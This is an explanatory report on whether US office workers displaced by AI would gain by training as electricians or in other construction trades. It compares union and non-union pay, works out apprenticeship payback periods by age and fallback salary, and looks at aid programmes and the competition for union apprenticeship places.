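BLS warns that union and non-union workers differ in occupation, age, region and size of employer. It does not adjust for these differences, so the pay gap does not measure how much a particular worker would gain by joining a union. Across all industries, for example, 12.6 percent of workers aged 45 to 54 belong to a union, compared with 4.7 percent of those under 25. The non-union group in construction may also include a larger share of labourers and other lower-paid workers.

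Even so, the difference between union and non-union pay matters a great deal to a clerical worker. Full-time office and administrative support workers had median earnings of $925 a week in 2024, only $49 less than non-union construction workers. The median union construction worker earned 61 percent more than the median clerical worker. For professionals, even a union construction job would usually mean a pay cut, since median weekly earnings were $1,610 in business and financial occupations, $1,773 in management and $1,921 in computing.

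Neither survey measures benefits, so the full difference between union and non-union jobs could be larger. Union construction contracts usually require employers to pay into shared health and pension funds for each hour worked. An office worker would need to compare these contributions with the health insurance and pension in other jobs they could get, and find out what happens to their coverage between projects.

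### Which office workers would gain?

Clerical workers have the most to gain. A customer service representative earning the median wage would make $18,420 more, or 41 percent, as an electrician earning the median wage. An office clerk would gain almost as much, a secretary $14,880 and a bookkeeping clerk $12,520. A computer support specialist would earn about the same. All of these workers would first have to spend several years on apprentice pay.

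Most professionals would take a pay cut. The same move would cost a market research analyst $15,570 a year, an accountant $20,490, a management analyst $38,670 and a software developer $72,790. Choosing a better-paid trade would help, but even the median elevator installer earns $26,000 less than the median developer.

Even low earners in some office occupations make about as much as the median worker in some trades, or more. Nine in ten software developers earn more than $82,460, according to BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. That is above the median in six of the eight trades in the table. Nine in ten management analysts earn more than $60,640, which is about what the median carpenter earns.

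Mid-career workers may lose more than these comparisons suggest, because pay tends to rise with age. Across all occupations, full-time workers aged 45 to 54 earned a median of $1,368 a week in 2025, compared with $1,143 for those aged 25 to 34, according to BLS. A 48-year-old accountant may therefore earn well above the median for accountants, and would start a trade as the least experienced person on site.

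If AI removed a quarter of the jobs in every office occupation, about 4.4 million of the 13 million displaced workers in the narrow count would come from office and administrative support. The median pay there is $47,450 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the median for construction trades is 23 percent higher. Another 6.7 million, about half, would come from management, business and finance, and computing, where the hourly medians equal about $127,000, $83,000 and $109,000 a year, respectively. Most people in these three groups would earn less in an ordinary trade, even after finishing their training.

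But a displaced worker can't choose to keep the old salary, so trade pay should be compared with pay in their fallback job, the best one they could get without retraining. A software developer who could find another development job would have little financial reason to become an electrician. If the best available job were in computer support, the median pay would be almost the same as an electrician's. If it were in customer service, the developer would earn far more as a qualified electrician.

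Some experienced workers appear to be looking at lower-level jobs already. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, cites data from the job site Indeed showing that people with more than ten years' experience made 30 percent of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026, more than any other group. Some may have lost better jobs, although people also apply for junior posts when they change field or want less responsibility. However, the number of advertisements for senior jobs was 14.7 percent higher than a year earlier, while entry-level advertisements had fallen by 7.5 percent.

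### Is a degree becoming less valuable?

The college wage premium, which is how much more graduates earn than people with only a high school education, has started to shrink. Catrinescu cites an estimate by Azar, Gine and Sanz-Espín that it has fallen from about 87 percent to about 78 percent since 2022 (0.626 to 0.575 log points). Azar and colleagues also find the first sustained fall in the relative demand for graduates since 1914.

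Azar and colleagues link about 28 percent of the fall in graduates' relative pay since 2022 to the displacement of tasks in occupations exposed to AI. That would mean AI has so far reduced graduates' pay by about 1.4 percent relative to that of other workers. If graduates' relative pay fell by as much again, they would still earn about 69 percent more than other workers.

The graduate pay premium also overstates what graduates would lose by entering a trade, because many people without degrees work in shops, restaurants and other jobs that pay less than the trades. Graduates earn 78 percent more on average than people without degrees, but the median accountant earns only 32 percent more than the median electrician. A smaller premium strengthens the case for a trade for school-leavers, who would also have to pay for college. Displaced workers with degrees can no longer avoid that cost, and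 a smaller premium matters to them mainly if it lowers the pay of their fallback job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that pay trends had so far differed little between occupations more and less exposed to AI, as Catrinescu notes. Office workers who find a similar job can therefore still expect similar pay. Those who can't find one have a much stronger reason to consider a trade.

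## How long does an apprentice earn less, and when does the switch pay off?

An apprentice electrician usually earns less than full pay for four or five years, starting at or slightly below half a trained worker's rate. Whether the move pays off depends mainly on what the person could earn without retraining. Someone who could otherwise earn $45,000 a year would make up the lost income during their sixth year on the median electrician's wage. Someone who could otherwise earn $60,000 would need about 30 years.

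### How apprentice pay rises

Federal rules require registered programmes to pay "a progressively increasing schedule of wages" that starts no lower than the minimum wage, according to eCFR's *Labor Standards for the Registration of Apprenticeship Programs* (2023). Each apprentice signs an agreement that must set out the wage scale and state whether the employer pays for class time, according to eCFR's *Apprenticeship agreement* (2026). Programmes decide the size of each increase. Most set apprentice pay as a percentage of the journeyman rate, so apprentices get a rise whenever journeymen do.

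Employers benefit from the schedule because they pay beginners only for what they can already do. The Indiana Department of Workforce Development's *Wage Schedule Rationale* adds that each step prompts a review of whether the apprentice has progressed enough for the next one.

The table compares hourly pay for electricians in three union programmes and one non-union programme. The unions are local branches of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW). The Los Angeles rates come from IBEW Local 11's *Inside Wiremen's Agreement* (2026), the Washington rates from JATC 26's *Inside Wireman ‘A’ Apprenticeship Program*, and the Detroit rates from ClickOnDetroit's *Electrical apprenticeship program offers career path without college debt*. The non-union percentages come from ABC of Wisconsin's *Exhibit A* (2025).

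| Programme | Starting pay | Last step | Journeyman rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, union (early 2026) | $26.00 (40%) | $55.25 (85%) | $65.00 |
| Washington, DC, union (June 2025) | $26.78 (45%) | $47.60 (80%) | $59.50 |
| Detroit, union (2025) | About $22 | – | Over $50 |
| Wisconsin, non-union (September 2025) | 45% | 75% | Varies by firm |

All four programmes last five years. Los Angeles apprentices move up a pay step every six months. Washington apprentices must work 1,000 hours to get their first rise, and most later rises require 1,500 hours and another year of classes. A Washington apprentice who is out of work for two months therefore loses two months' pay and may also wait longer for the next rise.

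New York's pay scale is lower and flatter. First-year apprentices in IBEW Local 3 have earned $19.25 an hour since April 2026, and fourth-year apprentices $26.25, according to the Joint Industry Board of the Electrical Industry's *1st Year Apprentice Wage and Benefits* (2025). At 2,000 hours a year, a beginner makes $38,500, less than the national median for customer service representatives, in one of the country's most expensive cities. Employers also spend nearly $20 an hour on a first-year apprentice's benefits and payroll tax, but most of that is not money the apprentice can use for living expenses.

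Most beginners will be paid on a non-union scale. Sherwood (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement of Natasha Sherwood* that non-union programmes take about two-thirds of new electrician apprentices. She works for the Independent Electrical Contractors, a non-union trade association whose programmes last four years.

The pay percentages in Wisconsin's non-union programme average 62% over the five years, almost the same as in Los Angeles, but they apply to a lower wage. The national median wage for electricians is $30.38 an hour, and 45% of that is $13.67, about half of what a beginner earns in Los Angeles or Washington.

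Wisconsin also sets a minimum for apprentice pay. The state treats a programme's wage scale as adequate if it averages 60 percent of the skilled rate over the whole apprenticeship, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Skilled Wage Rate Maps* (2026). For non-union construction workers, officials estimate the skilled rate as the mean of the top two-thirds of local wages in the trade. For carpenters in 2025, that rate ranged from $29.01 to $33.23 an hour across regions (ABC of Wisconsin, *ABC Carpentry (Construction)*, 2025).

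### How to find the payback date

To find out when a trade pays off, take each year's pay in the trade, subtract what the fallback job would have paid that year, and add up the differences until the total turns positive. A more careful version discounts later years, because $1,000 today is worth more than $1,000 in ten years' time:

Balance after n years = Σ (Tₜ − Fₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ⁻¹, for t = 1 to n

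Here Tₜ is trade pay in year t, Fₜ is fallback pay in the same year and r is the discount rate. If r is zero, the formula is the simple sum.

The next table applies the simple sum to someone whose fallback job pays $45,000, roughly the median for a general office clerk. It uses the median electrician's wage of $63,190 as the journeyman rate and assumes that an apprentice starts at 50% of that rate and gains ten percentage points a year.

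| Year | Share of full rate | Trade pay | Difference from $45,000 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $31,595 | −$13,405 | −$13,405 |
| 2 | 60% | $37,914 | −$7,086 | −$20,491 |
| 3 | 70% | $44,233 | −$767 | −$21,258 |
| 4 | 80% | $50,552 | +$5,552 | −$15,706 |
| 5 | 90% | $56,871 | +$11,871 | −$3,835 |
| 6 | 100% | $63,190 | +$18,190 | +$14,355 |

The worker is about $3,800 behind after five years and gets ahead in the third month of the sixth year. The shortfall peaks at more than $21,000 at the end of the third year, and anyone who drops out then has lost that money without qualifying.

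Discounting makes the switch look slightly worse, because the losses come before the gains. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the worker is $5,400 behind after five years but still gets ahead during the sixth. Someone who covered the shortfall with a credit card at 20 percent would not get ahead until the seventh.

Two of the assumptions are questionable, though they roughly cancel out. The pay steps are generous, averaging 70 percent of the full rate, compared with 62 percent in Wisconsin's non-union programme. With the Wisconsin steps, the worker would be $29,100 behind after five years and would get ahead during the seventh year.

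But journeymen earn more than the official median. If the difference is 13 percent, as in the rough estimate for plumbers, payback comes earlier, in the fourth year. With both corrections, the worker is about $3,600 behind after five years, almost the same as in the original example.

### How much does fallback pay matter?

Small differences in fallback pay can change the payback date by many years. The table gives the year the trade gets ahead, using the simple sum. The Detroit figures are based on 2,000 paid hours a year and, because the intermediate rates aren't public, equal yearly rises from $22 to $50 an hour.

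| Fallback pay | Median wage, steps of 50–90% | Median wage, Wisconsin steps | Detroit union rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 1 |
| $45,000 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 2 |
| $50,000 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 3 |
| $55,000 | Year 12 | Year 15 | Year 3 |
| $60,000 | Year 30 | Year 38 | Year 4 |
| $76,000 | Never | Never | Year 7 |

At the trade's median wage, switching is a reasonable investment for someone who would otherwise earn $45,000 but a poor one for someone who would otherwise earn $60,000, because the higher earner gives up more each year in training and gains less each year afterwards. A computer support specialist who could find another job at that occupation's median wage would never recover the cost of training.

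An office worker who earned $76,000 would never catch up with that salary in the trade. They would be $158,800 behind after five years and fall another $12,800 behind every year after that. This comparison is misleading if the old job has gone, because taking the $45,000 fallback job would also leave them $155,000 behind over those five years. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from losing the office job rather than from choosing the trade.

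The answer is very different at the Detroit rates. A first-year apprentice makes about $44,000, so a worker whose fallback job pays $45,000 gives up only $1,000 that year and comes out ahead during the second. After five years the gain is about $107,000. Even a worker who leaves a $76,000 job catches up by the end of the seventh year, or during the eighth with a 3 percent discount rate.

Julian Johnson, a fourth-year apprentice in the Detroit programme, has a degree from Michigan State University and used to work in environmental testing. Union programmes have limited places, though ClickOnDetroit presents his career change as a path that others can follow.

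Other cities fall between these cases. A Los Angeles apprentice working 2,000 hours would earn about $55,000 in the first year, so they would never fall behind someone earning $45,000. In New York, four years of apprentice pay at the 2026 rates add up to $180,000, the same as four years at $45,000. But office jobs in both cities may also pay more than $45,000, so a displaced worker's comparison needs local figures for both apprentice and office pay.

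The examples also assume that pay in the fallback job rises no faster than pay in the trade. That may be too pessimistic about office work, where people can be promoted. If fallback pay gained 2 percent a year on trade pay, the worker in the $45,000 example would only just get ahead by the end of the sixth year. If AI is pushing down fallback pay, the trade would pay off sooner.

### Does the switch still pay at 40 or 52?

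The switch takes the same time to pay off at any age, but older apprentices have fewer years left to earn the higher pay. The table gives the total gain by retirement over a $45,000 fallback job, discounted at 3 percent a year and rounded to the nearest $1,000. People can claim a reduced Social Security pension from 62, and those born in 1960 or later can claim the full amount at 67.

| Starting age | Retirement age | Years at full pay | Gain on median wage | Gain at Detroit rates |
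|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62 | 32 | $324,000 | $1,094,000 |
| 25 | 67 | 37 | $353,000 | $1,181,000 |
| 40 | 62 | 17 | $207,000 | $741,000 |
| 40 | 67 | 22 | $252,000 | $877,000 |
| 52 | 62 | 5 | $69,000 | $322,000 |
| 52 | 67 | 10 | $132,000 | $515,000 |

On these assumptions, even a 52-year-old gains from switching. A 40-year-old still gets about two-thirds of a 25-year-old's gain, because the younger worker's extra years of pay are far in the future and count for less.

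However, the gain at 52 depends on fallback pay and retirement age. With a fallback job at $55,000, someone who started at 52 and retired at 62 would lose about $19,000 by switching. If they worked until 67, they would gain $9,500. A 25-year-old with the same fallback pay would gain about $96,000 by 62. Older workers are also more likely to have the higher fallback pay, since many office jobs still pay more for experience.

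Someone who takes up physical work in their fifties may not be able to continue until 62. A 52-year-old who had to stop at 57, just after qualifying, would be $5,400 worse off than if they had taken the $45,000 job.

Union rates leave a much larger margin for error. At Detroit rates, a 52-year-old could turn down a $76,000 job and still be about $49,000 ahead by age 62. Few late entrants can count on those rates, but getting into a well-paid programme would matter more to them than starting a few years earlier.

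### What does the sum leave out?

Apprentices also give up time for classes. Federal rules recommend at least 144 hours of instruction a year but do not require employers to pay for it. At the hourly equivalent of a $45,000 salary, 144 hours are worth about $3,100. That figure is the value of time apprentices could otherwise spend earning, resting or looking after children, not an out-of-pocket expense.

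Programmes differ in how much class time is paid. ABC of Wisconsin requires employers to pay normal wages for 576 hours of classes over the five years, but apprentices must complete another 200 hours unpaid. JATC 26 gives Washington apprentices "attendance checks" for the days they spend at school in the first four years, if they complete the day's work. In the fifth year they attend one evening a week from September to May.

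In the Wisconsin programme, apprentices who finish their working hours but still have paid classes left stay on the last pay step until they complete the programme. A year at 75 percent of the median wage, instead of the full wage, would cost an apprentice $15,800.

Tools and travel can add to an apprentice's costs. ABC of Wisconsin expects apprentices to buy their tools by the end of the first year. According to SkillUp's *Inside Construction Wiremen Apprenticeship*, Detroit apprentices have to get themselves to the training centre and each job site, and they need a computer and internet access for homework, though the centre can provide these. In Washington, the committee moves apprentices to a new contractor every year, so their commute may get longer.

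Gaps between projects probably cost more than any of these. Suppose an electrician loses four weeks' pay a year during and after training, spends $1,000 on tools, and pays $2,500 a year more for travel than in the fallback job (for example, 20 extra miles a day at 50 cents a mile). If the fallback job pays $45,000, the payback date would move from the sixth year to the ninth. Unemployment benefits could replace some of the lost pay, but time out of work could delay the apprentice's pay rises.

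Benefits may make the switch more worthwhile, especially in union jobs. Los Angeles contractors contribute $15.64 an hour to health cover from the first day, or about $31,000 for 2,000 hours of work. However, a displaced worker may have to work a set number of hours before the cover starts, and it may not include a partner and children, so both are worth checking.

Pension contributions often start later than wages. For first-year apprentices, Los Angeles contractors pay 3 percent of wages into a national fund but nothing into the local pension funds. They pay about $19,000 a year into the local funds for a second-year apprentice and $36,000 for a journeyman, assuming 2,000 hours of work. The Ohio Department of Commerce's *Prevailing Wage Rate* (2025) shows that pension contributions for IBEW Local 129 apprentices also begin in the second year.

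These sums are large compared with the $18,190 a year that a qualified electrician gains in the basic example. But federal law lets a traditional pension plan require five years of service before a worker has a right to the money. An apprentice who leaves before then could lose it, and a 52-year-old who retires at 62 has only a few years after qualifying to build up a pension.

Deductions also reduce union pay below the stated wage. Los Angeles contractors deduct 8.5 percent of gross pay for a vacation fund, 3.5 percent for union dues and 25 cents an hour for a joint labour-management fund. A first-year apprentice on $26.00 an hour is left with $22.63 before tax. The vacation money still belongs to the apprentice, but an office worker with paid leave doesn't have to set aside wages for holidays.

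### Can a household manage on apprentice pay?

Switching to a trade that pays off in the sixth year doesn't help someone who runs out of money in the first. In the basic example, a worker's pay falls 58 percent, from $76,000 in the old job to $31,595 in the first year of the apprenticeship. A $2,000 monthly mortgage payment would have taken 32 percent of the old salary before tax. It would take 53 percent of pay in the $45,000 fallback job and 76 percent in the first year of the apprenticeship, leaving about $630 a month for tax and everything else.

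Almost no one could support a family on that without savings or a partner's income. A household that could just get by on the fallback salary would need about $21,000 in savings to cover the first three years, and more if the apprentice were ever out of work. Someone whose savings are mostly in a retirement account would have to consider the tax and any penalty for early withdrawal.

Overtime adds less to an apprentice's pay than it does later in the career. An apprentice on half the median wage earns about $22.80 an hour at time and a half, and would need 11 hours of overtime a week to match the $45,000 job in the first year. Those hours would come on top of classes, homework and commuting.

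Working hours can be a problem for parents too. In Los Angeles, a normal day shift can start as early as 5:00 am, before most nurseries open. A parent who used to work from home might have to start paying for childcare just as their income falls.

People in their twenties are less likely to have a mortgage or children, and some can live with their parents during the first year or two. Their fallback jobs also often pay less. A 25-year-old with a $40,000 fallback job gives up $8,400 in the first year and $10,500 in total before apprentice pay overtakes fallback pay. A 45-year-old with a $55,000 fallback job gives up $23,400 in the first year and $55,700 over the first four years.

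The beginning is also the least secure part of an apprenticeship. Federal rules allow a probationary period of up to a year or a quarter of the programme, whichever is shorter, during which either side can end the agreement without giving a reason. A worker who turned down a fallback job to start an apprenticeship could lose the place when their savings were lowest and find the fallback gone.

### What help is available?

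Unemployment insurance is mainly useful before an apprenticeship begins. People in full-time jobs normally can't claim it, and most states pay it for at most 26 weeks, about a tenth of a five-year apprenticeship. It can help again if a contractor lays the apprentice off, but states base the payment on recent earnings, so low apprentice pay leads to a low benefit.

Grants under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on job training, can cover course fees and sometimes transport or childcare. Veterans with remaining GI Bill benefits may get a monthly housing allowance during an apprenticeship. Few other American schemes are designed to top up a low wage for several years, which is what a mid-career apprentice needs most.

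Workforce Pell, a new federal grant for short courses, took effect on 1 July 2026. Ordinary Pell Grants, which help students with low incomes, generally require courses of at least 600 hours over at least 15 weeks. Workforce Pell covers courses of 150 to 599 hours over eight to 14 weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Opportunities and Flexibilities for Registered Apprenticeship Sponsors to Utilize Workforce Pell* (2026). People with a bachelor's degree can get a Workforce Pell grant if they meet the financial test, but people with a graduate degree can't.

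An apprenticeship's classes may qualify for Workforce Pell, though the apprenticeship as a whole does not. The usual 144 hours of classes a year fall just short of the 150-hour minimum, so the Department of Labor suggests adding some hours of work on site. Federal Register's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026) generally lets outside organisations provide no more than 25 percent of a course, but makes an exception for registered apprenticeships. According to the Department of Labor, their limit is 49 percent, and a college or other institution approved for federal student aid must provide the rest. A union training centre that teaches all its own classes would need a college partner.

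Apprentices will also get the money later than the official start date suggests. Federal Student Aid's *Effective Dates for Workforce Pell and Federal Pell Grant Ineligibility Provisions* (2026) told institutions that they could apply for approval from 1 July. But in September the U.S. Department of Labor explained that they can't apply for a course until their state governor has published the eligibility criteria. The course must also have run for at least a year, with at least 70 percent of its students completing it and 70 percent finding work. A new course for displaced office workers would therefore need other funding for its first year.

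Even then, the grant would do little for household income. Colleges deduct tuition and other costs first and give the student the rest. The amount depends on the course's length, so a 150-hour course brings only a fraction of a full-year grant. Many apprentices already pay little for classes. Joe Scott, the Detroit training director, describes the cost there as "subsidized and affordable". Workforce Pell may save apprenticeship sponsors money and lead some to train more people, but it doesn't raise the apprentice's wage.

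The financial test may also exclude recently displaced workers. Federal student aid forms normally ask about income from two years earlier, when an applicant may still have had a good salary. Applicants can ask their college's aid office to take a job loss into account.

Credit for earlier experience would be worth much more. Federal rules require registered programmes to offer this credit for proven skills, training or experience, and to pay the apprentice at the higher step. If the worker in the basic example could skip the first year, they would start on $37,914 instead of $31,595. The largest shortfall would be about $7,900 instead of $21,300, and they would get ahead during the fourth year instead of the sixth.

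Few office workers could expect a full year's credit, because the U.S. Department of Labor's *Work Process Schedule* (2026) sets model standards for electricians of 8,000 hours of work and at least 576 hours of classes. An engineer or a network technician has a better case than most, at least for some of the classes, since the additional subjects that ABC of Wisconsin's apprentices can study include blueprint reading, data communications, electronics and computer skills.

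Federal rules also allow programmes to advance apprentices for demonstrating skills rather than completing a set number of hours. Adults who learn quickly could reach full pay sooner this way, although they would still need some on-the-job training. But each programme chooses its method, and the model standards for electricians are based on hours.

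## How are union apprenticeships filled, and who gets in?

Union programmes test, interview and rank applicants to choose their apprentices. Three programmes that report both applications and places accept about 5 to 20 percent of applicants. Applying can still be worthwhile, because many late entrants who would barely break even on the median wage come out ahead on union pay. But the number of places depends on how much work contractors have, not on how many good people apply.

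### From application to first job

The Puget Sound Electrical JATC, the joint committee for electricians in the Seattle area, has a typical selection process. Its *Apprenticeship Program Standards* (2023) require applicants to be at least 18, hold a Washington driving licence and pay a fee. Applicants then have 60 days to submit their documents, including sealed transcripts from high school and any college they attended.

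To train as a general electrician, applicants, including accountants, must prove that they completed a year of high school algebra with a grade of C or better. A 45-year-old may struggle to find proof, but can instead take a college algebra course, a community college placement test or an approved online course. San Francisco's programme also accepts calculus or trigonometry, but not a diploma without proof of the course, according to the San Francisco Department of Human Resources' *International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, Local 6*.

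Applicants then take an aptitude test in algebra and reading, which the IBEW and its contractors prepare through a joint national training body. Applicants to Seattle's electrical apprenticeship need at least a 5, and those who score lower must wait six months to retake the test. Puget Sound Energy, a utility that uses the same test for its apprenticeships, accepts a 4 and recommends websites on school maths and reading comprehension. Most graduates should be able to pass after some revision.

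Everyone who passes the test gets an interview. The Seattle committee asks all applicants the same questions and ranks them by interview score, so a high test score doesn't move anyone up the list. Interviews at the utility last no more than 20 minutes, which gives a former office worker little time to explain a change of career.

Names stay on the Seattle list for two years. Applicants can be removed if they are convicted or fired for cause after the interview, but not if they are laid off. Before starting, successful applicants take a drug test, a medical exam and an agility test, and the committee checks their background.

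The committee offers jobs to applicants in rank order, but whenever possible it finds work for all current apprentices first. Other programmes give employers more choice. At Rogue Community College in Oregon, an employer can choose any of the top five applicants on the list. The college advises applicants not to quit their jobs or turn down other work while they wait.

Applicants can wait many months for an apprenticeship to start. In New Jersey, people who apply to IBEW Local 102 in August or December 2026 are applying for the class of September 2027, according to a listing from SHRM, a human resources association. Washington's programme accepts applications until 31 December 2026 and tests applicants between February and May 2027, according to Local 26 JATC's *Inside Wireman “A” Apprentice*. Its previous class was due to start in the autumn. Someone who lost an office job in December could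 therefore wait about nine months, but unemployment benefits run out after six months in most states.

The chance to apply is also easy to miss. Detroit accepted applications for five days in June 2025, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Trade Up* (2025). San Francisco opened applications for ten days in May 2026 and took only the first 1,000. In Los Angeles, the Electrical Training Institute opened applications at 7 am on four dates in 2026 and stops accepting them at 2,000. The New Jersey portal opens for three hours at a time and closes early if 200 would-be electricians apply.

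Moving to a city with more apprenticeship places may not help immediately. New York's Local 3 requires applicants to have lived in the metropolitan area for the previous two years, according to JIBEI's *Apprentice Program*.

### How many applicants get a place?

The table shows applicants' chances of getting into three union programmes. The Chicago figures come from IBEW's *Chicago Local Expands Opportunities for Apprentice Applicants* (March 2025) and cover communications technicians as well as electricians. The other figures come from LaborPress' *IBEW Local 25’s apprenticeship drives interest in electrical trades on Long Island* and Elevator World's *Application Spots Fill For IUEC Local 23 in Portland* (2025).

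| Programme | Applications | Places | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago electrical, average round | Over 1,000 | About 200 | Just under 20% |
| Chicago electrical, recent peak | Over 4,000 | About 200 | Just under 5% |
| Long Island electricians, one intake | 884 | 45–50 | 5–6% |
| Portland elevator constructors, 2023 | 713 | About 65 | 9% |

On Long Island, nearly 500 of the 884 applicants passed the aptitude test. An office worker who is good at maths and reading therefore has better odds than the average applicant, but still only about one in ten. The interview stage eliminates a much larger share of people than the test does, and office experience doesn't obviously help with it.

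In Portland, 224 of the 713 applicants passed the review, test and interview and got onto the list. About 160 of those 224 never got a job from it. They had met the programme's standard, so better preparation alone would not have produced more places.

People can apply again, and some apply to several programmes, so their chance of eventually getting in is higher than their chance in a single round. Someone with a 10 percent chance each year would have a 27 percent chance over three years if the results were independent. The results probably aren't independent, because a person who interviews badly once may well do so again. The Portland union takes applications only every other year, so three attempts there would take at least four years.

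Other programmes give only the number of places. WFJEATC, the electrical committee for Westchester and Fairfield counties, near New York City, was recruiting 15 electricians for the year to June 2026. The two counties have many office workers, a lot of whom commute to Manhattan. Baltimore's Local 24 has a record intake of more than 200, according to IBEW's *Local Lines*.

### Are more people applying because of AI?

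Interest in apprenticeships has risen, but AI is only one possible reason. Fore (2026), in *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat*, reports a surge in applications from Generation Z for commercial electrical apprenticeships. Marketplace's *AI is pushing young people toward the trades* (2025) links young people's interest in the trades to uncertainty about office jobs and doubts about whether college is worth the cost.

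The timing of Chicago's increase suggests causes other than fear of AI. The local had received its 4,000 applications by March 2025, more than a year before the record month for layoffs that companies blamed on AI. On Long Island, the training director credits the union's links with high school vocational classes. The head of the Portland elevator union credits its outreach, which includes 40 to 50 career fairs a year. Union officials may overrate their own recruiting, but these explanations are at least as well supported as fear of AI.

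Limits on applications also hide how much demand has grown. Applications to Portland's programme rose only 5 percent, from 713 in 2023 to 750 in 2025, but 750 is the maximum. The programme did not reach that limit in 2023 and reached it in less than 36 hours in 2025.

The published totals don't separate graduates from school-leavers, so the share of applicants with degrees is unclear. Marketplace interviewed two graduates training near Seattle. Brendan Hancock, 40, has an English degree and used to teach abroad. Chris Reed studied sociology and went to work in a bike shop after graduating just before the Great Recession. Their cases show that programmes admit graduates well past school age, but neither lost an office job to AI.

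The clearest change is among younger people. Ryan Bradt, who runs another electrical school near Seattle, has seen many more applicants come straight from high school. Seattle's public schools have filled both of their courses for future building workers and are opening a third. The courses' coordinator says more of the pupils now have white-collar parents, who ask whether the choice is "smart". Displaced office workers would compete with these teenagers.

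### Why are there so few places?

Each apprentice needs a contractor with work to offer, so committees can't admit everyone who qualifies. Don Finn, who heads the Chicago local, said he would take all 4,000 applicants if he could, "but it's just not possible". The local still had about 200 places even though applications had quadrupled. If AI displaced millions of office workers, many more people would apply, but that would not give contractors more work.

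The need for supervision also limits how many apprentices a programme can take. Federal rules require each registered programme to set a ratio of apprentices to journeymen that allows for training, safety and steady employment. Contractors in central Ohio aim for one apprentice per journeyman, according to Michael Schroeder, a foreman and member of IBEW Local 1105, in Knox Pages. He says demand is so high that the actual ratio is between six and 16 to one. Contractors can evidently exceed the target in a boom, but Schroeder admits that having five beginners for each journeyman slows down urgent jobs.

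Union members also have reason to worry about the next slump. In union construction, the local keeps a list of members who are out of work and refers them to contractors, so a larger membership means more people sharing the available work. If a local has 1,000 members who each earn $100,000 in a full year, and work falls by 10 percent, each member would lose $10,000 if they shared the remaining work equally. If the local had added 200 members during the boom, each would lose $25,000. The newest members would be among those out of work, possibly halfway through their training.

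Marketplace says that Hancock is guaranteed a job when he graduates. Union programmes do help their apprentices find work, but no committee can guarantee that contractors will have enough of it.

Demand can vary within a single county, as Knox County in Ohio shows. IBEW Local 1105 covers the south of the county and has so much data-centre work that, on the day Schroeder spoke to Knox Pages in 2026, 15 contractors wanted 150 people. When too few journeymen were available, apprentices filled many of the jobs. Schroeder says the local has enough projects for 15 to 17 years. Local 688 in Mansfield, which covers the north, has been laying off apprentices, according to a careers adviser at a local high school rather than the union. If that's right, applicants living a few miles apart could have very different prospects in the same year.

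Some of the demand may not last. Data centres account for about 40 percent of the hours that building trades members work in the Columbus area, according to *Dorsey Hager talks record apprenticeship outreach* (America's Work Force Radio, 2026). If a local expanded to meet this demand and construction then slowed, it could end up in Mansfield's position, with far more apprentices to place.

### Do unions restrict entry to protect wages?

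Critics argue that unions admit too few apprentices in order to keep trained workers scarce and well paid. Current members gain from a shortage and help run the committees that decide how many people to train. The long queues also suggest that pay is higher than needed to attract apprentices. An employer with 20 applicants for each place could normally offer lower wages and hire more of them, but a union contract fixes the rate.

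The unions reply that intake follows contractors' demand. Contractors share control of the committees and have little reason to turn away apprentices they could use, since apprentices cost less than journeymen. Programmes also expand when there is more work, as in Baltimore. Hager, who leads the Columbus building trades council, says Local 1105 and Local 683 in Columbus are among the fastest-growing IBEW locals in North America. Local 1105 also lets apprentices fill journeymen's jobs, which a union that cared only about keeping workers scarce would not do.

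The growth in busy areas is good evidence that intake responds to demand. But this doesn't fully answer the critics, because demand depends on the wage. Contractors who pay journeymen $50 an hour win fewer projects and need fewer apprentices than they would at $35. High pay can therefore limit the number of places even if unions don't deliberately turn anyone away. Lower pay would probably create more places, but it would also make them much less attractive to a 45-year-old.

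### How much of the training is union?

Union programmes are fewer but larger than non-union ones. Non-union providers ran 93 percent of registered construction programmes in 2025 but had only 31 percent of the apprentices, according to Associated Builders and Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Program Enrollment Up 60%, Growing Faster Than Unions* (2026). The average union programme therefore had about 30 times as many apprentices as the average non-union one.

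ABC, whose members are mainly non-union, credits non-union training with the "vast majority of growth". That is true of the number of programmes but not of the number of apprentices. Non-union enrolment rose by 60 percent between 2020 and 2025, compared with 21 percent in union programmes, but each side added about the same number of apprentices. For every 100 apprentices in 2025, 69 of them in union programmes, there had been 76 in 2020, with 57 in union programmes and 19 in non-union ones. Each side therefore added about 12, and the union growth rate was lower only because union programmes were already much larger.

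These figures support the unions' claim to be the main trainers in construction. About one construction worker in ten belongs to a union, yet union programmes have more than two-thirds of registered apprentices. The comparison somewhat overstates the unions' share of training, because many non-union firms train people outside the registered system.

Natasha Sherwood testified that non-union programmes take about two-thirds of new electrical apprentices. ABC's figure of 31 percent isn't directly comparable, because it covers everyone enrolled in all trades, not just newcomers in one. Non-union programmes would also have a larger share of newcomers than of total enrolment if their apprentices were more likely than union ones to leave early.

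ABC puts the number of construction apprentices at about 324,000, including rough estimates for eight states that did not report complete data. About 224,000 of them would be in union programmes. Even counting every year of training, these union apprentices equal less than 2 percent of the 13 million displaced workers in the narrow count.

### What are the other ways in?

Non-union programmes are often the most practical alternative, because they are numerous and applicants can approach contractors directly instead of waiting for an annual window. ABC's chapters alone run more than 450 programmes in over 20 occupations. The number of places is still modest. In Wisconsin, ABC had 679 first-year apprentices across all its trades in August 2025, nearly 100 more than a year earlier, according to ABC of Wisconsin's *ABC Apprenticeship Enrollment Sets New Record* (2025).

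Workers who start at a non-union firm can still join a union later. More than 100 of the nearly 1,000 people at a Columbus recruiting event in 2026 already worked for non-union electrical contractors and had come to compare pay and benefits. Local 683 was keen to recruit them. These workers will be strong competition for applicants who have only office experience.

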